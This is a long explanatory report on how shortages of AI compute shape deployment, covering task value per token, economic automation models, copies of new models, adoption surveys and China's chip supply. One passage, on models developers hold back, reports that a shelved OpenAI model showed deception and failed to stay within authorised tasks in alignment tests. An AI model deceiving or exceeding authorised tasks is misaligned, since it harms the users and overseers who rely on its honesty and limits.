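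An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. The 33 million agents could therefore work as many hours as 139 million employees, and the 171 million as many as 718 million. Li and Bye acknowledge that delays in building data centres could postpone this. The comparison also assumes that there is useful work for the agents at all hours, which is more likely for software testing than for answering customers.

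### Which tasks get the tokens

When tokens are scarce and buyers compete on price, the tokens go first to the tasks with the highest value per token, meaning what the task is worth to the buyer divided by the number of tokens it needs. An analyst can rank tasks in this order and allocate the available capacity from the top of the list.

Epoch AI's example of a high-value task is an hour of debugging, which costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The table uses values from those ranges and adds two invented tasks. Tokens cost $10 per million at first.

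| Task | Worth to the buyer | Tokens needed | Value per million tokens | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at $20 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debug a program | $75 | 500,000 | $150 | $5 | $10 |
| Check an invoice against a contract | $3 | 100,000 | $30 | $1 | $2 |
| Answer a routine e-mail | $0.60 | 40,000 | $15 | $0.40 | $0.80 |

At $10 per million, all three tasks are worth doing with AI. At $20, the e-mail costs more than it is worth, and at $40 the invoice does too. The debugging remains worth doing until the price passes $150.

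Suppose that at the original price users want 10 trillion tokens a day for debugging, 20 trillion for invoices and 70 trillion for e-mails, but the chips can produce only 30 trillion. The price has to rise above $15 to clear the market, and users stop using tokens for e-mails. Token use falls by 70%, and the number of tasks falls by 89%, from about 2 billion a day to 220 million. But the total value of the work falls by only a third, from $3.15 billion to $2.1 billion.

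This is why scarcity slows broad use more than high-value use. In this example, deployment would collapse if measured by the number of users or tasks, but would fall much less if each task were weighted by its value.

Higher prices also reduce the number of tokens buyers spend on tasks they still give to AI. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $75, the first 100,000 tokens fix it 70% of the time, and another 400,000 raise the success rate to 80%. The first 100,000 tokens are worth $525 per million, but the next 400,000 are worth only about $19 per million. At a price of $20 per million, the buyer still uses AI to debug but stops paying for the extra reasoning.

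The ranking is less reliable in practice, partly because a task that drops out at one price may move to a smaller model instead of disappearing. If a small model can answer the e-mail at $2 per million tokens, the answer costs 8 cents and is still well worth buying.

Value to the buyer also depends on the buyer's budget. A company may pay more for advertising copy than a student can pay for tutoring, even if the tutoring does more good.

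The biggest qualification is that providers in 2026 mostly rationed with usage limits, which hit people who run coding agents, a use near the top of the ranking. A shortage can therefore hold back high-value use as well. For example, a programmer could lose an afternoon's work while other people kept asking chatbots trivial questions.

### Economic models in which compute limits automation

Economists have built the same idea into models of the whole economy, in which the amount of computing power determines how many tasks AI does.

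In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that users can adjust, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on C, the capability of the best model. C is measured as effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware and includes any boost from reasoning longer. Above a starting threshold C₀,

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share already automated, and T is the compute that would automate everything. If f₀ is 5% and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in C automates another 24% of all tasks.

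A second equation determines how much of that work gets done:

digital workers on a task = compute for running AI on it / compute that one worker's output requires

Training and running AI use the same limited supply of compute. In a made-up example, a planner has 100 units and uses 50 for training, which leaves 50 to run the model. An easy task needs 1 unit per digital worker. A hard task needs 5, because the model has to reason at length to make up for its limited training. The planner can therefore run 50 workers on the easy task or 10 on the hard one. If using 70 units for training meant the hard task also needed only 1 unit per worker, the remaining 30 units could run 30 workers on either task. More training therefore reduces the amount of easy work the planner can get done, but can increase the amount of hard work.

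In *GATE*, more compute widens the range of automated tasks and adds AI workers to each, and the extra output pays for more compute. Tasks that still need people slow this growth, especially if displaced workers can't move into them.

*GATE* has a serious weakness as a guide to a shortage because it assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so it has no competing companies, prices or usage limits. Electricity and chip manufacturing limit growth only through a general rule that faster investment costs more, and the paper lists modelling them directly as future work. The model also leaves out the supply of training data, an omission that, according to the paper, could make its dates for automation too early.

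Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh make a related assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do all human work. They assume that tasks differ in complexity and that AI can do every task below a level that rises as computing advances. The share of tasks automated therefore depends on how many lie below that level. Korinek summarises two of their scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Full automation takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and five in the other, where fewer tasks are very complex.

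Those dates are close to being assumptions, because the scenarios match the upper and lower ends of a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and nobody has measured how complex the world's tasks are. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that the last and hardest tasks could affect the date of full automation more than the average task does.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens once AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute. In the simplest case, where the economy can't keep growing unless every kind of work expands, total output Y approaches

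Y = A × (Q + the sum over skills of CEU × H)

Q is the stock of compute, and H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace one of those people in the most demanding task they can do. A is the output that one unit of compute produces. People and compute add together, so output can grow as fast as compute does without more workers.

Suppose there are 100 units of compute and 50 workers, each equivalent to one unit. Output is 150A, and workers receive a third of it. When compute reaches 1,000 units, output is 1,050A and each worker still earns A, but together they receive less than 5% of the total. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, although total wages are higher than in an economy without AI.

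The path to that point depends on what is scarce. If algorithms are the limit, AI takes over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages can drop suddenly. If compute is the limit, AI takes over a task only when the wage it saves exceeds the value of the compute it uses. This is the value-per-token rule applied to the whole economy, so within each group of workers, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. A compute shortage would therefore give people more time to move to other work.

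In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object mainly to Restrepo's treating the growth of compute as given. They point out that progress in chip performance per dollar has slowed and that AI still costs orders of magnitude more than people at many tasks. They cite a computer vision study which found that, for many tasks AI could already do, human labour would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also object to the assumption that doubling compute and labour doubles output, because scarce minerals or energy could prevent that.

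The cost of AI has been falling much faster than in that study. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in 1.8 years, compared with 6.6 years if costs halve annually. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and costs in ordinary workplaces may fall more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that prices on OpenRouter fell 3.4-fold a year at fixed capability, and at that rate the same disadvantage would disappear in 3.8 years.

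Thompson and colleagues expect the real transition to be mixed, with compute limiting some tasks and capability limiting others. That seems more realistic than either of Restrepo's pure cases. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, but his model's conclusions follow from its stated assumptions regardless of that role.

### How many copies of a new model can start work

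When a developer finishes training a model, it has one set of weights and can load them onto as many chips as it has. The number of copies that can work at once is then

copies = output tokens per second on the developer's chips / tokens per second per copy

For the longest requests, with 128,000 input tokens, scaling Epoch AI's figure of 0.5 billion tokens a second up to all the world's chips gives 1.25 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had about 8% of the world's computing power on average in 2025, enough for 0.1 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, one of these labs could run about 2.9 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 if it used all its chips. It could run about 700,000 copies of a model that needs four times as much computing power per token, as GPT-5.5 may. Fewer copies would start on the first day, because the lab also needs chips for its researchers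 and for customers of its older models.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also estimated "millions" of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. At 500 words a second each, they would produce about 0.67 billion tokens a second, more than all of the world's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce in late 2025 at the longest context. The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency and on specialised inference chips.

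Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the number of copies at release matters greatly for governance because it determines how much a new model can change the world in its first weeks. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he considers what happens if developers improve models mainly by letting them reason longer. A model that needs 100 times as much inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. The first AI to match people at some job might even cost more than they do, which would give governments time to see it demonstrated, and researchers time to study its safety, before it spread.

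Expensive inference also makes stealing a model's weights less attractive, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. Releasing weights openly does less good and less harm, because few people can afford to run the model well. But someone who wants only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, could buy enough inference to get them.

Ord also expects access to AI to become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless man drink the same Coke, and said that the era when something similar was true of AI was over.

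Laws that identify powerful models by their training compute could miss some of them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below that threshold, that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* builds on this argument and proposes three reforms to rules that focus on training.

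Ord's 1% figure probably exaggerates the loss of copies. A developer could reach the same capability with more training, but that would usually mean a larger model, which uses more compute per token. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much training compute, so 100 times as much inference would be worth roughly 10 to 100 times as much. Model size tends to grow with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would be about 3 to 10 times the size. The model that reasons longer could then do between a thirtieth and a tenth as many tasks as the equally capable larger model.

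Falling costs also limit how long the delay lasts. If costs fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate, the full hundredfold penalty would last less than two years. That would give a regulator useful time but not permanent protection. Newer models also don't always reason longer. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote fewer output tokens than its predecessor on longer prompts.

The amount of work done may also grow more slowly than the number of copies. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate and combine the results. For example, if each copy needs the previous one's answer, a thousand copies will finish no sooner than one.

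Ord softened some of his claims between versions. In the first version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February, he argued that longer reasoning would make open models and securing weights less important. By October he claimed that it would "somewhat" lower their importance. Ord also accepts that thresholds based on training compute remain useful, because the most capable models are likely to combine heavy training with heavy inference.

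Ord also describes a scenario with the opposite effect on the number of copies. A developer could use long reasoning inside the lab to produce excellent answers, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way and surpassed the best human players, though Ord notes that nobody had yet shown the method working as well for language models. If it does, the finished model could be cheap to run, and outsiders might not learn how capable it was until millions of copies started work.

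## Checking whether compute is what holds deployment back

Some obstacles to deployment would remain even with more chips, such as a hospital's lawyers not letting software read patients' records. Before blaming slow deployment on a shortage of compute, an analyst therefore has to check what users do when they get more of it. If compute is what limits deployment, customers should use new capacity almost as soon as it opens, and heavy users should report that limits block their work. Otherwise, companies with ample access should still adopt AI slowly and leave part of what they pay for unused.

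The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether compute holds deployment back. OpenAI had to pause sign-ups even after greatly expanding its computing capacity, and most companies using Claude told Futurum that limits had slowed or blocked their work. But VentureBeat found that most organisations running AI in production used GPUs that sat idle at least half the time.

Anthropic's results are mixed too. Its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter even though it was spending far more on computing. If a lack of chips had been the only limit on sales, growth should have slowed less. This is weak evidence, though, because researchers may have used many of the new chips, and part of the extra spending went toward the high price of short-term rentals.

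### Many light users and a few heavy ones

The US Census Bureau has the longest official record of business adoption of AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the measured share to about 18%. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is about 1.5-fold growth a year.

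Large companies use AI more, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows from the same survey.

| Employees | Businesses that used AI in the previous two weeks, average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

About six in ten of the largest businesses reported no AI use. Any of them could have bought a few chatbot subscriptions, so a chip shortage can hardly be the reason. Some of these answers are probably wrong, since the person filling in the form may not know what colleagues use.

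The survey is also easy to misread. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of its data seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, because the share using it had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. On the broader question, large companies' share then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October. Since 19 October, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which could disrupt the series again.

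Surveys of executives give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the gap arises because the Census counts all firms equally, whatever their size. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

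The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If they make 30 requests in that time and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, each executive uses 30,000 output tokens a week. Meta's average employee uses about 4.5 million in five working days, 150 times as many. A billion people with the executives' habits would need 50 million output tokens a second, about 1.3% of the capacity of the racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, even on the low estimate of 3.8 billion tokens a second. A billion people with the Meta employees' habits would need 7.4 billion, nearly twice that capacity, before allowing for agents' longer contexts.

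A shortage therefore limits how heavily people use AI much more than how many people use it. Growth figures are consistent with this. The share of American businesses using AI grows 1.5-fold a year, while tokens through Google's API grow 4.6-fold, so the average customer's token use probably roughly triples each year.

### Checking, liability and data

Compute is a small part of the cost of most professional work. If a person needs h hours to do a task by hand and c hours to check the AI's version, and the AI's version is acceptable with probability p, then

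expected hours with AI = c + (1 − p) × h

because the person has to do the task by hand whenever the AI's version fails.

Suppose the lawyer from the earlier example needs four hours to compare a contract with the firm's older ones, and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. If the agent cites the clause behind each conclusion, the lawyer can check its work in an hour. Including the time to redo the comparison when the agent is wrong, the lawyer spends 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours on average. If the agent gives no citations, the lawyer has to reread nearly everything, so checking takes 3.5 hours and the average rises to 4.3 hours, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

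The agent's 50 requests cost about $3 at the 6 cents per request estimated earlier for a large Anthropic model. The firm would pay ten times that in the first case, but in the second it wouldn't want the agent even if tokens were free.

Compute can still help indirectly, since a second agent could look for mistakes and attach citations, which would raise p and reduce c. Some of what looks like a checking problem may therefore be demand for more tokens that nobody has yet learned to use well.

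The firm also remains liable if a missed clause costs its client money, so a lawyer will want to read the important clauses however good the agent's record is. And the agent needs the older contracts, which may be stored in several systems and contain other clients' confidential information. Someone has to decide which of them the agent may open, and adding accelerators doesn't speed up that decision.

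Still, these obstacles don't seem to stop companies from trying AI. Medical records are confidential and mistakes can be dangerous, yet Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The obstacles more likely restrict which tasks a clinic gives to AI, which the Census question doesn't measure.

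### Reorganising the work

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok reports a similar Census result from the winter of 2025–26, when 95.7% of responses indicated that AI had not changed employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

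Executives who use AI for 90 minutes a week would not expect much more. But reorganisation may also take time, as it did with electricity. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories gained little from electric motors while they kept layouts designed for steam, with one large engine driving every machine through shafts and belts. In the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied only slightly more than half of American factories' mechanical power, even though electricity had not been scarce for most of that time.

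Companies' AI pilots often fail for a similar reason. Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT found in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that only about 5% of the specialised AI tools companies considered ended up in use with measurable results. They mainly blamed tools that did not learn from feedback or fit into daily work, and explicitly ruled out infrastructure as the core problem. Their sample was small and the study predates most of today's agents, so the 5% figure is out of date. Their explanation is more likely to still hold, because even when an agent can do a task, someone has to change the procedure around it.

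Scientists are much heavier users. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Respondents said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as earlier stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

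Suppose researchers in a laboratory think of 10 hypotheses a month and can test eight. AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20, but experiments still need equipment and cell cultures, so testing rises only to nine. Results increase by an eighth, while the backlog grows by 11 a month instead of two. Doubling the laboratory's supply of tokens would then mostly add to the backlog, unless AI can also pick out the hypotheses most worth testing.

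The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and Google, which helped run it, sells AI. But Google has little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks that more AI use can't remove.

### Models that developers hold back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported that the problems included deception and a failure to stay within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

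GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a better model. They might have had to wait anyway, since OpenAI was already short of capacity for the previous Astra model.

Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause holds back deployment however many chips Anthropic has. The training delay could temporarily help deployment, since Anthropic can use some of the chips meant for that run to serve customers.

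Under either decision, people keep the models they already have. They would therefore lose a great deal from a pause, but only in tasks that today's models don't already do well. A pause would start to hurt Anthropic's sales within months, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old.

### China's chips and tokens

China is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of a long compute shortage. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20% of the American level, with about $139 billion expected in 2026 compared with around $800 billion in the United States.

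According to official figures in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If officials counted 16-bit operations, as they usually do, that equals about 2.2 million H100s, or 11% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world in May. China's capacity is growing about as fast as the world's, from a small base.

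According to the same figures, utilisation of China's computing facilities is 71.4%. They could still run short every afternoon, because a fleet just large enough for its busiest hour averages about 69%.

Figures for Chinese token use are far less consistent. *MWC Shanghai 2026 Reveals China's AI Infrastructure Lead* (廖, 2026) gives figures for early 2024 and March 2026, citing the head of the National Data Administration. *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* (Economic Daily, 2026) adds a figure for the end of 2025, and *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026) adds one for June.

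| Date | Tokens a day in China |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion |

China's daily token use grew 1.4-fold from December to March, equivalent to about fourfold a year. If it then reached 500 trillion by June, it would have grown 3.6-fold in three months, which is hard to believe of a country short of chips. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast for the year that averages 274 trillion a day. If the June figure is right, China had already used about 37 quadrillion tokens by the middle of the year. The forecast would then leave 63 quadrillion for the second half, or about 340 trillion a day, a third less than in June. The June figure probably includes calls that the others leave out.

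Even the March figure is high for the number of chips in China. It comes to 4.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about a third of Exponential View's estimate for the world, produced with about a tenth of the world's computing power. Each unit of Chinese computing power would then produce roughly four times as many tokens as a unit elsewhere. Smaller models are a likely reason. American labs also use a large share of their chips for research, and the domestic total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

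### Where the chips come from

Chinese suppliers have replaced much of what Nvidia used to sell. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), the investment firm AdValorem's summary of figures from the research company IDC, reports that China received just over 2 million accelerators in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that most developers of the strongest models still depend on Nvidia for training. A domestic chip that isn't good enough to train those models can still relieve a shortage of inference compute.

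Chip counts also hide large differences in speed and memory, and memory is scarce in China too. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, a smaller rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. Memory prices rose everywhere, so export controls can't be the only cause of these increases.

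Companies with different access to chips behaved differently. Alibaba designs its own chips and can use more data centres abroad. Tencent has less of both, and Rhodium Group finds that Tencent's capital spending drifted downwards in 2025 because it couldn't get enough accelerators. The shortage evidently limited Tencent's capacity, but Chinese users didn't necessarily get less AI, since some of them could go to Alibaba.

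Chip supply improved in 2026 as domestic output rose and Nvidia's H200 began to arrive, with more shipments from August. Rhodium Group expects AI capital spending by the 13 companies it follows to double this year, but IDC expects the number of accelerators shipped to rise only 19%. Much of the extra money must therefore be going to more expensive or faster chips and the buildings that house them.

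### How Chinese providers ration

Moonshot explicitly described a compute shortage when it paused new Kimi K3 subscriptions. According to 杨 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, the company said that requests over 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were approaching the limit of its clusters. It planned to sell Kimi's coding service separately from its ordinary apps to later subscribers, which would let it limit heavy users without refusing light ones.

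DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, rationed use by time of day. From August, it charged half as much outside peak hours, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026). Cloud companies raised the price of computing itself, by over 30% for some services at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Economic Daily, which warns that weaker AI companies could be forced out of the market.

Token prices, however, often fell. Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99% in May, and Tencent's cloud division cut its prices for DeepSeek's models by up to 97.5% in June. Tencent therefore raised prices for some kinds of computing and sharply cut them for some tokens in the same year, as happened in America.

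A price rise is also weak evidence of scarcity. DeepSeek aims to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it will bring in six times its cost, which implies a gross margin of 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Zhou cites a report that the actual margin was 82.9% in the first seven months of the year. A company with that margin can easily absorb more expensive chips. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, attributes price rises at several Chinese developers to their wanting a better return after a long price war. The gap between DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices is better evidence of scarcity, because a company that only wanted more profit would have less reason to discount off-peak use.

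### Rented chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips that the US government won't let them buy. Data centres in Southeast Asia offered Nvidia's newest accelerators over the internet, and American controls on shipping chips to China didn't clearly cover this. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

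Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

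12,000,000 / 15,800 = 760 H100s

The limit is very low for a large AI service. It applies to linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

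Some capacity has already moved. The roughly 300 megawatts that 华尔街见闻 described as looking for new tenants would hold about 144,000 GB300 chips if it held no others. Counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, that is about a sixth of the computing power inside China. Parekh expects the rule to leave more chips for American labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term, so it could ease the shortage in the United States by worsening the one in China.

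### Slower deployment or cheaper models

There is good evidence that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for its KV cache as the previous generation, and the company passed part of the saving on to customers. China's three big telephone companies sell token plans for 9.9 yuan a month, less than $1.50, according to 廖. They would not sell plans that cheaply if serving light users took many chips.

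But competition and low incomes also favor cheap models, and not every developer built them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion for each token, more than three times as many as K2.6 uses. Zhou cites a test in which renting eight B300s cost about $17.70 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens combined. Moonshot built the model during a chip shortage and ran out of capacity for it within days. Scarcity seems to have slowed the use of the largest models while ordinary use moved to smaller ones and kept growing.

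Adoption figures can't show how much was lost. Xinhua reports that over 30% of Chinese manufacturers with sales above 20 million yuan use AI. That figure is hard to compare with the similar American shares because it leaves out smaller manufacturers and other industries, and because its examples include cameras that look for tiny defects, which don't need a language model.

Rhodium Group concludes that a lack of finance, as well as a lack of chips, limits Chinese AI companies' spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American cloud companies in a similar position sold bonds, but Chinese AI companies depend on share sales and bank loans. They also earn much less from AI than the American companies do. More chips alone would therefore not bring China's investment up to the American level.

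Wages affect deployment too. Where engineers earn less, saving an hour of debugging is worth less to a buyer, so fewer tasks justify paying for an expensive model even when chips are plentiful. The Chinese state also promotes AI in factories, which probably raises adoption regardless of how much compute is available.

The 90-day deadline on 17 February 2027 will help distinguish the effect of chip supply from these other causes better than any comparison between countries. Wages, finance and state policy will hardly change in a few weeks, but the supply of rented chips may fall sharply. If Chinese providers then tighten limits and widen the gap between peak and off-peak prices, compute was holding back their heavy users. If their token volumes keep rising while the average model gets smaller, the shortage will mostly have changed which models people use.
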